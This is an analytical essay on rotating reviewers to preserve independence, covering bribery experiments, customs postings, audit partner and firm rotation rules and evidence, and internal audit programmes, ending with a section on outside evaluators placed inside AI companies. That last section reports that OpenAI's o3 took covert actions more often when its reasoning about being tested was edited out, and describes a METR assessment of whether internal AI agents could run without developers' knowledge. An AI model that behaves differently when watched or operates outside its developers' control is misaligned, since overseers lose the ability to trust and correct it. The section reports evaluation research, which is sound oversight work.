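Later experiments broadly support the effect on officials, but their results for firms differ. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, ran bribery games in both countries. Officials in both returned fewer favours to strangers than to regular partners. Firms offered significantly less under rotation in Germany but not in China. According to U4, Bühren linked this difference to *guanxi*, the strong ties of trust and mutual obligation in Chinese business life, which might lead a firm to expect a favour even from an official it has never met.

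Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, changed the rules so that an official who took a bribe was committed to returning the favour. Rotation did not reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but it did reduce how often officials accepted them and how often they made harmful decisions. In Abbink's game, an official could keep the bribe and still decide honestly, which may be why his officials did not refuse more often. When officials could not do that, rotation seems to have led some to refuse the bribe.

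There is also a theoretical reason why firms might keep bribing. In a model that U4 describes, a broker who stays in one place builds a connection with each new official and sells it to many firms. Rotation makes it too expensive for a single firm to court every new official, so more firms go through the broker, and under some conditions corruption rises. Frequent rotation can discourage the broker, but it also costs more.

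### What happened when governments moved officials

Evidence from real offices is scattered and mostly weak. Much of it comes from customs services, where one official can decide how much tax a trader pays. Moldova moved 168 customs staff between July and December 2002. After 80% of the staff at the Cahul office had changed, the administration reported that the office collected more revenue in a week than it had in the previous month. But this figure comes from the administration that made the change, and it covers one office for one week. Traders and staff may also have behaved better for a while because headquarters was watching.

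In a Kenyan survey of 107 people who worked with customs, 70% agreed that rotation had raised revenue, but nobody compared their opinions with the accounts.

Elsewhere, moving staff achieved little. In Serbia in the 1990s, corrupt networks adapted quickly to new border crossings. Newcomers bring a fresh view only if their last posting had better habits. Several rounds of rotation failed to stop bribery in a customs division in Shenzhen, in southern China, because staff had copied the practices of other divisions.

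Rotation gave officials in some governments something new to sell. Customs officials in Benin paid bribes to get lucrative posts and then extorted more from traders, partly to recover the money. A secretary in the Mexican customs administration sold the secret rotation schedule to organised criminals. Most of the Turkish police officers in one study thought their service applied its rotation policy unfairly, and one admitted getting a false health report to avoid a transfer he believed his superiors had arranged for political reasons.

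Embedded reviewers have most reason to worry about the Turkish case, because a manager with the power to transfer people can use it against those who report awkward findings. The FAA's treatment of Bobby Boutris shows how easily that can happen. A fixed schedule that applies to everyone gives a manager less room for this than case-by-case transfers do, but it also lets the people under review know when to expect a newcomer. That predictability is a serious drawback with smugglers, but with a nuclear plant or a bank it probably matters less than protecting the reviewer.

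The harm rotation does to performance is better documented than its benefits, at least partly because nobody tries to hide it. Poor planning for rotation in El Salvador's customs service left some staff without the access they needed, which caused widespread delays. Police in Namibia considered rotation a good remedy for corruption but seldom used it because it was expensive. Romania repealed compulsory rotation for sensitive public posts in 2016, reportedly in part because people associated it with punishment under communism. U4 also cites research on relocated employees, which found that those who moved to a post of the same rank, as most do under scheduled rotation, were less satisfied and quit more often than those who moved with a promotion.

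Italy's customs agency limits these drawbacks by setting shorter postings for riskier roles. Germany's five-year rule applies only to vulnerable posts for a similar reason. Neither arrangement shows how long a tour should be, but both concentrate rotation in the posts where a corrupt relationship would do the most damage.

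## Rotating the partners and firms that audit company accounts

The evidence on rotation is better for company auditing than for customs services, because governments have required auditors to rotate for decades and researchers can compare thousands of audits. A listed company's managers prepare its annual accounts, and an outside audit firm checks them and publishes an opinion. One of the firm's partners, the *lead partner*, runs the audit, and another, the *review partner*, checks the team's main judgements. The firm's managers and junior staff do most of the work. In *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) studied the audits of 3,333 American companies between 2008 and 2014. The median audit took 6,530 hours, the median time worked by a lead partner was 293 hours, and the median fee paid by a company was $1.35 million.

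A company chooses and pays its auditor, and can look for another if it dislikes the auditor's questions. Resident inspectors don't face this pressure because a nuclear plant can't replace the NRC. The audit firm, which is the lead partner's home group, therefore has its own reason to keep the company happy. Rotating the partner can end her friendship with the company's managers, but her firm still wants the fee. Replacing the firm weakens that financial interest too, but costs much more.

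### The limits on partners and firms

American, European and international rules all limit how long a partner may serve, but only the European Union also limits the firm:

| Rules | Who must leave | Longest service | Time away |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lead and review partners | 5 years | 5 years |
| United States | Other partners with a large role | 7 years | 2 years |
| United States | Audit firm | No limit | |
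| European Union | Main partners on the audit | 7 years | 3 years |
| European Union | Audit firm | 10 years, with extensions | 4 years |
| International code | Lead partner | 7 years | 5 years |
| International code | Review partner | 7 years | 3 years |
| International code | Other main partners | 7 years | 2 years |

From the 1970s, the American accountants' professional body required lead partners to leave a client's audit after seven years and stay off it for two. Congress shortened the seven-year limit in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron went bankrupt and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, wrote the detailed rules in 2003 and exempted some small audit firms, which may not have a second partner to take over.

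The European Union's limits date from a 2014 regulation and cover "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Each country may extend the ten-year limit for audit firms to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or to 24 if it hires two firms to do the audit jointly. In exceptional cases a national regulator may then grant up to two more years. Countries may also set shorter limits.

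IESBA changed the international code in 2017. The code counts a partner's years cumulatively, so stepping aside for a year doesn't restart the count. IESBA's *Long Association Staff Q&A* (2017) describes a temporary option, since expired, for countries to keep the lead partner's time away as short as three years.

The American limit applies to the individual partner, even if she changes firms. PwC (2003) reproduces an SEC staff answer about a lead partner who moves to another audit firm and continues to audit the same company. The staff said her earlier years still counted, so she had only two of her five left.

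Many large audit firms supported rotation in 2003 but asked the SEC for a shorter cooling-off period. Critics replied that a partner could then serve as the company's "relationship partner" during the break and take charge again afterwards. In China, where the cooling-off period was two years, Firth, Rui and Wu (2012) found in *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* that a company's old partner was more likely to return if auditors had heavily corrected its accounts just before the two years ended. Returning partners also tended to treat their former clients more favourably, so a company could apparently escape a strict new partner by waiting for the old one to return.

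### Why the United States left audit firms alone

In 2002, Congress also considered limiting how long a firm could audit the same company, but postponed the question for more study. According to TXCPA's *The Case for and Against Mandatory Rotation of Audit Firms* (2024), GAO surveyed larger audit firms and Fortune 1000 companies and concluded in 2003 that mandatory rotation might not be the best way to strengthen auditors' independence. Of those that responded, 79% believed that changing firms raised the risk of an audit failure in the early years. Most also thought mandatory rotation would do little to relieve pressure on the lead partner. Nearly all the larger audit firms expected first-year costs to rise by more than 20%.

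These respondents knew auditing well, but they also had a stake in the answer. Audit firms stood to lose long-standing clients, and companies expected to pay more.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to inspect audit firms, reopened the question in 2011. Its chairman, James Doty, said that its inspectors kept finding "examples of seemingly unrestrained enthusiasm" among auditors, according to Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011). Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor at the University of Alabama, told the magazine that his research had found growing familiarity between auditors and clients but no significant gain from rotating firms instead of partners, so he thought firm rotation "may be overkill".

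Most of the comments the PCAOB received opposed mandatory rotation of audit firms. In 2012 Congress exempted many newly listed companies from any future rotation rule, and in 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid such a rule. The bill didn't become law, but by early 2014 the PCAOB had stopped working on the idea without ever proposing a rule.

### What changes when the partner changes

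American lead partners must leave after five years, so Gipper and colleagues could follow a company through a partner's whole tour and into the next. They had confidential PCAOB data on 17,903 yearly audits by six large firms, and estimated a model of this form:

$$Q_{it} = \beta\,T_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + a_i + b_t + c_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$Q_{it}$ is one measure of the quality of company $i$'s audit in year $t$, and $T_{it}$ is the lead partner's year on that audit, from 1 to 5. $X_{it}$ covers changing factors such as the company's size and debts. The term $a_i$ accounts for the company's permanent characteristics, $b_t$ for effects specific to the calendar year, and $c_{it}$ for how long the audit firm has had the client. $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining chance variation. $\beta$ measures how quality changes with each further year a partner leads the audit, mostly by comparing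 each company with itself in different years.

They tried ten measures of audit quality. The most common in this field are based on *accruals*, the part of a company's profit that has not yet arrived as cash and depends partly on estimates. Unusually large accruals may mean that the auditor let managers make the company's results look better than they were. Other measures include whether the company later had to correct its accounts (a *restatement*) and whether PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor had gathered too little evidence.

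Of the ten measures, only the announcement of restatements changed with the partner's tenure. Companies announced one in about 6% of years, and the rate fell by half a percentage point with each year of the partner's tenure. The share of accounts that later needed correcting did not change with tenure. Companies announce a restatement when somebody finds an old mistake, so new partners probably found more of their predecessors' errors but let through as many new ones as longer-serving partners did. A successor from the same firm evidently exposes some mistakes, even though this embarrasses her colleagues.

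The lack of change is more convincing for some measures than for others. The model could have detected a yearly change in accruals as small as 0.07% of a company's total assets. PCAOB inspections are more relevant to candour because they judge the audit itself, but they covered only about one audit in ten. The estimate for them is so imprecise that the share of inspected audits with a finding could have risen by about two percentage points a year, which would be a serious decline in audit quality over a five-year tour.

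The audit firms' own inspections give weak evidence that audits get worse the longer a partner stays with a client. The firms had major findings in 8.8% of the audits they inspected, and that rate rose by 0.8 percentage points with each year of a partner's tenure. Chance alone would produce a link this strong about one time in eleven, and Gipper and colleagues advise caution.

The costs of changing partners are easier to see. The next table compares each year of a tour with the third, and the asterisks mark differences too small to distinguish from chance:

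| Partner's year | Audit fee | Hours worked by the whole team | Hours worked by the lead partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4% lower | 2.2% higher | 2.8% higher |
| Second | 0.4% lower* | 0.9% higher | 1.4% higher* |
| Fourth | 0.8% higher* | 0.6% lower* | 4.6% lower |
| Fifth | 0.7% higher* | 0.3% higher* | 15.5% lower |

At a company with the median fee and hours, the audit firm would work about 140 extra hours and earn $19,000 less in fees during a new partner's first year. Companies seem to use the change to bargain for lower fees, since fees fell more in cities where audit firms competed harder. The extra time spent on familiarisation is tiny compared with that at a nuclear plant, where a new resident needs a year or two to learn the site. One likely reason is that the lead partner works less than 5% of the hours and the rest of the team can stay.

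Gipper, Hail and Leuz repeated their main conclusions in the published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*. Another American study was slightly less favourable to new partners. CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020) reports that Kuang and colleagues searched 1.3 million company filings and found 171 changes of partner that companies attributed to the five-year rule. They found no decline in quality towards the end of a partner's term and no improvement after a change. They did find some evidence of more misstatements in the first year or two under a new partner, but urged caution because the sample was small and misstatements are rare.

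This evidence does not show that five years is the right limit. Gipper and colleagues point out that they could not observe longer tours and that a longer limit might have given similar results. The lack of change over five years could mean that partners stay candid for much longer, or that the rule removes them just before they become less candid.

### Do auditors become stricter before they leave?

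The loan officers at the Argentine bank wrote more honest reports when they expected a successor. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) looked for a similar effect among Chinese auditors. They had data on *audit adjustments*, the corrections an auditor makes to a company's draft profit before publication. These are a more direct measure than accruals because they record what the auditor changed. Adjustments were more frequent in a partner's last year before a compulsory change and in the new partner's first year.

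The rise in the first year looks like the effect of a fresh view. The rise in the last year looks like the Argentine pattern, but it has another possible cause. A departing partner no longer needs the goodwill of the company's managers, so she can argue with them more freely. If that is the reason, the successor hardly matters, and a partner might behave the same way even if nobody were taking over the audit.

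In 2012 Harvey Pitt, a former SEC chairman, described an imaginary auditor who takes two years to learn where a company's problems are and stops caring in her last year or two because she is about to lose the client. On that view, a five-year limit wastes most of the five years. American lead partners' hours do fall sharply in their fifth year, but Gipper and colleagues found no matching fall in quality. Part of the explanation is that the next partner has already started work.

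The Chinese and American results also conflict less than they seem to. The main quality tests in the American study fit a straight line through the five years. If quality is higher in both the first year and the last, as it was in China, that line is flat. Separate estimates for each year are needed to show whether American partners follow the same pattern.

Italian listed companies have had to change audit firms since 1975, and for many years a firm could serve three terms of three years before it had to leave. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, found that auditors insisted on more cautious accounts in the third term than in the first two, when they still hoped for reappointment. This fits the goodwill explanation at least as well as the successor explanation.

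### Replacing the whole firm

Changing the audit firm is much more disruptive than changing the partner. Gipper and colleagues found 431 changes of firm and compared the first year under a new firm with the first year under a new partner from the old firm. They estimated that the new firm charged about 15% less and worked about 9% more hours, though it recovered most of this over the next four years. PCAOB inspectors were also about 14 percentage points more likely to find fault with the new firm's audit; the average across all inspected audits was 34%. The 14-point estimate probably rests on only about a hundred inspected audits by new firms.

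New firms were also more likely to report a serious weakness in a company's financial controls. Gipper and colleagues attributed this to unfamiliarity, as they did the inspectors' findings. But when such reports became more common after the lead and review partners changed together, the researchers saw the increase as a benefit of fresh eyes. That explanation seems more plausible to me in both cases, because a report of weak controls is an adverse finding about the company, which an independent reviewer should be willing to make.

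These companies mostly chose to change firms, so they may have been in trouble or in dispute with their auditors. Compulsory changes avoid this problem. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2014) studied compulsory changes in Italy in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*. The new firm worked about a sixth more hours than normal in its first year and charged about a sixth less, then raised its fees. The company's reported earnings were of lower quality in the firm's first three years than later in its tenure. In South Korea, Kwon, Lim and Simnett also found start-up costs and low initial fees around compulsory changes of firm.

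Low initial fees can themselves threaten independence. A firm that takes on a client at a loss needs to keep it long enough to earn the money back, so it has the most to lose from offending the client's managers in the early years of the engagement.

The best argument for limiting how long a firm can audit the same company is that mistakes last longer when the firm stays. In a 2018 study described by CPA Practice Advisor (2018), Singer and Zhang examined 3,465 companies and found that each further year with the same audit firm made misstatements last about 2% longer. After ten years, misstatements lasted about 18% longer than in a firm's first year. Singer and Zhang could not distinguish any further increase after ten years from chance, and concluded that a fresh look helps only in the first ten years.

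If the delay in catching misstatements stops growing after ten years, a firm in its 20th year is still 18% slower than a new one, so replacing it would still help. But a limit shorter than 20 years would add little. If misstatements arise evenly over time, they would last on average about 9% longer than in a first year under a ten-year limit, and about 14% longer under a 20-year limit. The shorter limit would therefore make misstatements about 4% briefer, but each company would have to pay for an extra change of firm every 20 years, and weaker audits seem to follow such changes. The European rule, which lets countries choose 20 years with a tender, may therefore sacrifice less than it seems to.

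The calculation assumes that long tenure causes the delay. Companies that keep the same auditor for decades may differ from other companies in ways that a limit on audit firms' tenure would not change.

### Why the studies disagree

Researchers have variously found that rotating partners improves audits, worsens them or makes no difference, sometimes in the same country. One reason the findings differ is that researchers often mix compulsory changes with other kinds. Of the 3,852 changes of partner within a firm in the American data, 38% happened before the five-year limit. In some earlier American studies, researchers did not have partners' names and assumed that each partner stayed for the full five years, so they must have put many changes in the wrong year.

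Some early partner changes have an obvious cause, such as retirement or promotion, and audit quality was not unusual before those. Before the unexplained ones, restatements and serious PCAOB findings were both more common. Gipper and colleagues infer that audit firms removed some partners because their work was poor. A study that counts such removals as rotation will attribute to rotation an improvement that came from replacing a bad auditor.

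Replacing a partner early can also punish one who did the job well. Arthur Andersen took Carl Bass, a partner who had challenged Enron's accounting, off the Enron audit before the company collapsed. In the American data, inspectors found faults in the audits, which suggests that firms more often removed weak partners, but the averages can't show how many partners were removed for being too strict.

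The estimated effect of tenure also depends on how the data are analysed. When Gipper and colleagues used a simple model to compare different companies in the same industry, accruals appeared to improve as partners stayed longer. The effect was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for more differences between the companies, and it was zero in their strictest model, which compared each company with itself and used total accruals. An earlier American study found that longer tenure helped, but it covered only 90 audits. With so few, it would be hard to tell whether partners were becoming more skilled or well-run companies tended to keep their partners.

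The effect of rotation may depend partly on the legal system and the audit market. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, studied 273 listed Chinese companies after China introduced five-year rotation in 2004. Audit quality improved for three years after a compulsory change. The gain was largest in provinces with weakly developed legal systems and many competing audit firms, and there was none where the law was more developed. American auditors face lawsuits, regular inspections and investors who read the accounts closely, so rotation may improve their audits less. If so, rotation would be most useful in organisations where nobody else checks the reviewers.

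In most of these studies, the rest of the team stays when the partner leaves. The staff who test the invoices know which managers are helpful and which questions went badly last year, and they tell the new partner. Studies of partner rotation therefore measure the effect of changing one or two people at the top, which is also what American bank supervisors do. A weak result is little evidence about the effect of moving a reviewer who works alone.

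### How audit firms hand over a client

Audit firms have decades of experience in changing partners while keeping the client, and they start early. At large and complex companies, they may choose the next lead partner up to two years before she takes over. She then *shadows* her predecessor, following the audit and taking on some of the work while the old partner is still in charge.

The hours in the American data fit this account. At larger companies, partners' combined hours were about 4% higher in the lead partner's last year than in her third, while her own hours were about 16% lower. New lead partners at these companies worked no more in their first year than lead partners did in their third. At smaller companies, where there was no sign of shadowing, new lead partners worked almost 6% more. The evidence is indirect because the PCAOB changed how it collected hours in 2012, so the figures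 for all partners and for lead partners come from different years.

Newer partners worked about 5% longer in their first year with a client than in their third, while experienced partners worked hardly any longer. So a home group that has to replace someone at short notice might prefer a person who has done several handovers, even if she has never seen the team.

Audit firms can also stagger changes so that the lead partner and the review partner don't leave in the same year. The European regulation requires firms to rotate their most senior staff gradually, as individuals rather than as a whole team. Staggering keeps someone on the team who remembers the reasons for earlier decisions. The drawback is that a reviewer who stays may also defend those decisions. In the American data, companies were about two percentage points more likely to announce a restatement in the first year after both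 partners changed together than after other changes of partner.

Shadowing has the same drawback, because a new partner who has spent a year or two alongside her predecessor may already accept that person's view of what is normal. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) lists shadowing, gradual rotation and standardised methods as practices that could prevent a fresh look. Gipper thinks the care audit firms take over handovers is a likely reason he and his colleagues found so little benefit from new partners.

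An organisation with embedded reviewers could instead have the newcomer read the files alone and write down her concerns before she spends a few months with the person she is replacing. She would still learn where everything is, and her first list would remain for comparison with her later views.

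## Company staff who pass through internal audit

Internal auditors often take another job in the same company when their rotation ends, sometimes under a manager whose work they reviewed a few months earlier. Audit partners, by contrast, move to other clients when they reach their tenure limit.

*Internal audit* is the department that tests whether the rest of a company has its risks under control. Its staff might check whether a hotel pays only for food that arrived, or whether former employees can still log in to the payroll system. The department's head, the *chief audit executive*, usually reports both to senior managers and to the *audit committee*, a group of board members who oversee the accounts. Internal audit is the auditors' home group, but it protects them less than the NRC's regional offices protect resident inspectors, because the auditors work for the same company as the people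 they review.

### Who joins, and for how long

Hendrix, Wai and Sioe, in *Non-auditors in the internal audit function* (2020), describe the ways in which people with no training in auditing join these departments:

- A *rotational auditor* comes from another career, spends one to five years in internal audit and intends to leave for a different job.
- A *guest auditor* helps with one or more audits and then goes back to her normal work.
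- A *subject expert* contributes specialist knowledge, often to only part of an audit.

A company can fill any of these roles with its own staff or outside hires. Guest auditors from inside the company are on secondment in the strict sense, but many rotational auditors leave internal audit for a better job than the one they had before.

Over half of companies with an internal audit department use it as what researchers call a *management training ground*, according to Messier, Reynolds and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function as a Management Training*. These companies either hire auditors in order to move them into management or bring in employees for a short spell before promoting them. Hendrix and colleagues interviewed 19 people, most of them chief audit executives, at 17 organisations with offices in the Netherlands. Only a few of these organisations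 staffed internal audit entirely with rotational auditors. Most took on a rotational auditor when the move suited somebody's career.

### What the company gains

A rotational auditor who ran a warehouse last year knows which stock counts people skip when they are busy. Unlike a resident inspector, who has to learn the plant, a rotational auditor already knows the business but has to learn to audit. The departments in the Dutch interviews spent between part of a day and a week teaching newcomers the basics, then relied on supervision. Recruits from outside the company may need longer to learn its procedures and culture, according to *Talent Management*, a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body.

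Managers also seem to listen more to auditors who are on their way to becoming managers. In *The Value to Management of Using the Internal Audit Function* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2018), 355 surveyed chief audit executives thought senior managers were more likely to use recommendations from such auditors than from others. Two experiments, with 147 executives and 47 online workers, confirmed this, mainly because people credited the future managers with more natural ability. The company benefits only if the recommendations are good, since a reputation for talent would help a bad recommendation just as much.

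The programmes also help with recruitment. Many internal audit departments struggle to find suitable people, and the prospect of a good job at the end of the tour attracts candidates. Rotational auditors also take what they have learned about risks and controls back to the business.

### What happens to the audits and the accounts

External auditors can do less testing of their own if they trust internal audit's work enough to rely on it. Messier and colleagues found that external auditors charged higher fees to companies that used internal audit as a training ground. In an experiment, external auditors considered internal auditors at such companies less objective than other internal auditors, but no less competent, which may explain the higher fees.

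The higher fee shows that the practice costs the company money, but it is only indirect evidence that the practice makes internal auditors less candid, because external auditors can misjudge them. Companies that use internal audit as a training ground may also differ from others in ways that raise the fee.

The company's accounts provide a better test than anyone's opinion of the auditors. Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015), in *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality*, first interviewed 11 chief audit executives and two audit committee chairmen about how rotation might affect the accounts. They then tested these ideas on company data. Companies that rotated their internal auditors had significantly lower financial reporting quality, meaning less reliable accounts. Several controls reduced the harm:

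- the same people led or supervised internal audit from year to year;
- the audit committee oversaw the department;
- managers oversaw and directed its work.

The accounts suffered less when management gave the auditors more direction, which suggests that part of the harm came from inexperience. If the only cause had been auditors wanting to please their future bosses, more direction from those bosses should have made things worse. The external auditors in Messier's experiment, however, thought the problem was objectivity, not skill. Both problems may be real, and a company that deals with one may still have the other.

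The people Hendrix and colleagues interviewed disagreed with the academic findings, consistently saying that staff from the business made audits better because they understood the context and made useful recommendations. Hendrix and colleagues suggest that both sides may be right, since the academic studies mostly concern financial reporting, whereas the interviewees were talking about audits of operations. A warehouse manager plausibly adds more to an audit of warehouses than to one of the accounts. But the interviewees ran these programmes or worked in them, and nobody checked their views against the results of the audits.

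One of the academic findings is also weaker than it looks. Hendrix and colleagues cite Hansen, Starliper and Wood (2013), who found lower internal audit quality in rotational departments, especially where the chief audit executive was also on rotation. They measured quality by combining experience, certificates, training, department size and objectivity, so a department full of newcomers will score badly on experience and certificates even if it finds every fault.

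### The problem of the return job

Experiments can isolate the effect of expecting a management job, because the researchers decide which auditors expect one. In *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised*, Rose, Rose and Norman gave 74 internal auditors a case in which managers wanted to record revenue aggressively, and measured how willing the auditors were to resist. Auditors who expected to move into senior management were less objective.

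Rose and colleagues also varied how much control the board had over these promotions, and found that giving the audit committee more power made the auditors less objective too. Letting directors rather than managers choose an auditor's next job may therefore not protect her objectivity. Perhaps an auditor who needs a promotion tries to please whoever awards it, and directors, like managers, may prefer higher profits. This need not conflict with the finding by Christ and colleagues that audit committee oversight helps, since a committee can review the department's work closely without deciding its auditors' promotions.

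In a second experiment, Hoos, Messier and colleagues (*An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, 2018) asked 79 experienced internal auditors from the gaming industry to assess a large investment that management and the audit committee viewed differently. They varied whether the audit department was a management training ground and whether the auditors reported to senior management or to the audit committee.

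In an experiment by Hoos and colleagues, auditors in departments used as a training ground assessed risks more as management wished when they reported to senior management rather than the audit committee. In other departments, the reporting line did not significantly affect the risk assessments. Auditors in a training ground also recommended the investment more favourably. The risk assessments support having rotational auditors report to the audit committee. However, auditors recommended the investment more strongly to the audit committee than to management, which the researchers had not expected. The auditors may have been trying to persuade the committee on management's behalf, though the experiment can't confirm that.

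In both experiments the auditors judged cases on paper and would not have to share an office with the manager concerned, so the pressure in a real company may be stronger. However, real auditors also have colleagues who read their work, which may weaken the pressure.

### The 12-month rule

The profession's main safeguard is a rule in the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) that internal auditors must not assess specific activities for which they used to be responsible. The IIA presumes that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if she provides *assurance* (an independent judgement on whether something works properly) about an activity she was responsible for in the previous 12 months. She may give advice on it if she first discloses the possible impairment to whoever asked for the advice.

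The rule stops people auditing their own work, but it does little about friendships, because it covers only activities the auditor was responsible for. A manager who ran a division's purchasing could audit the same division's warehouses in her first month as an auditor, even if her old boss ran both. Some of the Dutch organisations went further and kept rotational auditors from auditing any part of the area where they had worked, typically for a year. Several barred guest auditors from auditing their own department and had them sign a letter for each audit declaring no conflict of interest.

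There is no matching 12-month rule for the job an auditor is moving to. Instead, she has general duties to avoid conflicts of interest, disclose anything that may impair her objectivity, and not leave findings out of her reports. These duties depend on the auditor to speak up, whereas a supervisor can enforce the 12-month rule just by checking her CV.

A company could hardly copy the FDIC's one-year bar on lead examiners joining banks they have examined, because an auditor who had reviewed most of its divisions could then join few of them. It could instead keep an auditor from auditing her next division during her last 12 months in internal audit. An auditor returning to the division she came from would also have to stay off its audits in her first year, so on a three-year tour she could audit it only in the middle year. It would be simpler to keep her off those audits altogether and let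 her colleagues ask her questions about the division.

### Rotating everyone or keeping a core

A department can rotate all its auditors or keep some permanently and rotate the rest. Take an invented department of 12 people with three-year tours and evenly spread arrivals. In the second version, four of the 12 are permanent and have served eight years on average:

| | Everyone rotates | Permanent core of four |
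|---|---|---|
| Newcomers each year | 4 | 2 or 3 |
| Average time in internal audit | 1.5 years | 3.7 years |
| Auditors who will need a job in the business | 12 | 8 |
| Who can lead an audit | Someone who will soon leave | Someone who is staying |

The permanent core takes up a third of the places that could go to future managers. But with a core in place, someone remembers what a division promised to fix five years ago, and the final judgement on each finding can be made by someone who won't be returning to a job elsewhere in the company. Hendrix and colleagues found support for this arrangement in earlier research and in their interviews. The lead auditor is a permanent member of staff who reviews the temporary auditor's work and keeps overall responsibility for the audit. The permanent staff also provide the steady supervision that reduced the harm in the data Christ and colleagues studied.

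However, the lead auditor can check only what the rotational auditor writes down. If a rotational auditor from the treasury department decides not to mention a risky trade, a lead who knows little about trading is unlikely to notice. Adding a second specialist from outside the company would help on the most important audits. Smaller organisations in the Dutch interviews already hired outsiders as guest auditors, often because every employee with the right knowledge had a conflict of interest.

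Permanent auditors can also grow too close to a division they have audited for eight years. The company can easily deal with this by having them swap divisions every few years, as the FDIC could have its case managers swap banks.

The chief audit executive's post is the most important one to keep out of the rotation. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, describes large companies that let promising executives run internal audit for three to five years. Most of these executives come from finance and expect to return there, so they oversee audits of former bosses they may work for again. Richard Chambers, then head of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), told the Journal of Accountancy that this "undermines the appearance of objectivity of the individual". But he also thought some of these executives had achieved a great deal because they brought a fresh perspective, according to FM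 Magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence*.

The IIA suggests that the audit committee help choose and evaluate the chief audit executive, and examine her assessment of the company's risks especially closely. The 12-month rule also applies to her, so if she had been responsible for the company's accounts, someone else would have to oversee audits of them for her first year, a third of a three-year tour.

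### Two months before going back

Suppose Nadia, who used to manage purchasing for the hotel chain's resort division, is nearing the end of three years in internal audit. In two months she will return to the division as deputy to its finance director. While testing a payment system that all the chain's hotels share, she notices that the resorts have paid a linen supplier twice for the same deliveries. The finance director approved both payments.

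The 12-month rule does not apply, because the auditor left the division 34 months ago. Keeping her off audits of the resorts would not have helped either, because she was auditing a central system. If she reports the fault, she will start her new job with an angry boss, which she could avoid by writing it up as a clerical error.

Her incentives would be different if she were going back to replace the finance director. Like the new loan officers at the Argentine bank, she could report bad news without harming her career. She would also have a reason to report everything, and even to exaggerate, because a fault reported now would be blamed on him, while one that came to light a year later might be blamed on her. In both cases, somebody else should judge how serious the fault is.

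Under the IIA's standards, Nadia must tell the chief audit executive or a designated supervisor about the conflict. The chief audit executive decides whether it affects her work. If it does, he must discuss it with the division's managers, senior management or the board, and settle what to do. The wording lets him go to the board first, which is sensible here because the finance director is the division manager most involved. If the chief audit executive himself expects a job in finance, he must disclose that conflict to the board.

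He should probably give the finding to a permanent auditor, who would retest the payments and rate the fault. Nadia would hand over her notes and take no part in the rating. She could then truthfully tell her new boss that the rating was not her decision.

All this depends on Nadia recording the fault, and whether she does depends on her job and pay. Internal audit should complete her final appraisal and set her last bonus without consulting the resort division. The IIA warns against basing an auditor's pay mainly on the views of the managers she reviews. It also warns against paying by the number of findings, which would reward her for exaggerating. The standards do not specify who sets her pay after she returns. For the first year it could be the chain's group finance director, who is senior to the man she reported.

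The company should also put the job offer in writing early, so that the finance director can't withdraw it on his own. If she reports him, she should be able to move to another division, but the company shouldn't force her to. A forced move, like the FAA's treatment of Bobby Boutris, could discourage her colleagues from reporting.

One of the practices Hendrix and colleagues collected addresses the same worry for a whole department. Managers tell rotational auditors that the people who challenged the business hardest have usually gone on to desirable management jobs. This will reassure auditors only if it is true. A company could check its own records by listing everyone who left internal audit in the past ten years and comparing the next jobs of those who reported serious faults with those of people who did not.

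## Outside evaluators placed inside AI companies

Unlike internal auditors, who work for the company they review, the evaluators who moved into AI companies during 2026 work for other organisations, most of them small nonprofits. But the company still decides whether to let them in, what to show them and whether to have them back, whereas a nuclear plant can't turn away the NRC's resident inspectors.

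The evaluator with the most placements is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and whether they behave as their developers intend. Its early work with developers was informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes pilot tests before a model's release, for which companies gave METR some non-public access and computing credits but made no lasting commitment. Even in June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public post (METR, 2026).

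### Why evaluators want to be inside

An outsider usually tests a model by sending it questions and reading the answers. This works less well once models can recognise a test. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception by AI models, ran an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the reasoning that the o3 model wrote out before acting. When they removed the passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Evaluators with ordinary access cannot make such edits. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research therefore asks developers to give outside evaluators the same access as internal ones.

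Apollo has an interest in that conclusion, but the experiment supports it. It is less clear that this kind of access requires evaluators to work on site, since Apollo suggests they could do the sensitive work in isolated computing environments. The case for being on site depends more on access to employees. After an AI system misbehaves, METR wants to interview employees and study the training that might have encouraged the behaviour, as well as read the system's transcripts.

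### Four companies and a three-week stay

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company decided which of its secrets METR could disclose. METR then published a joint report without needing the companies' approval.

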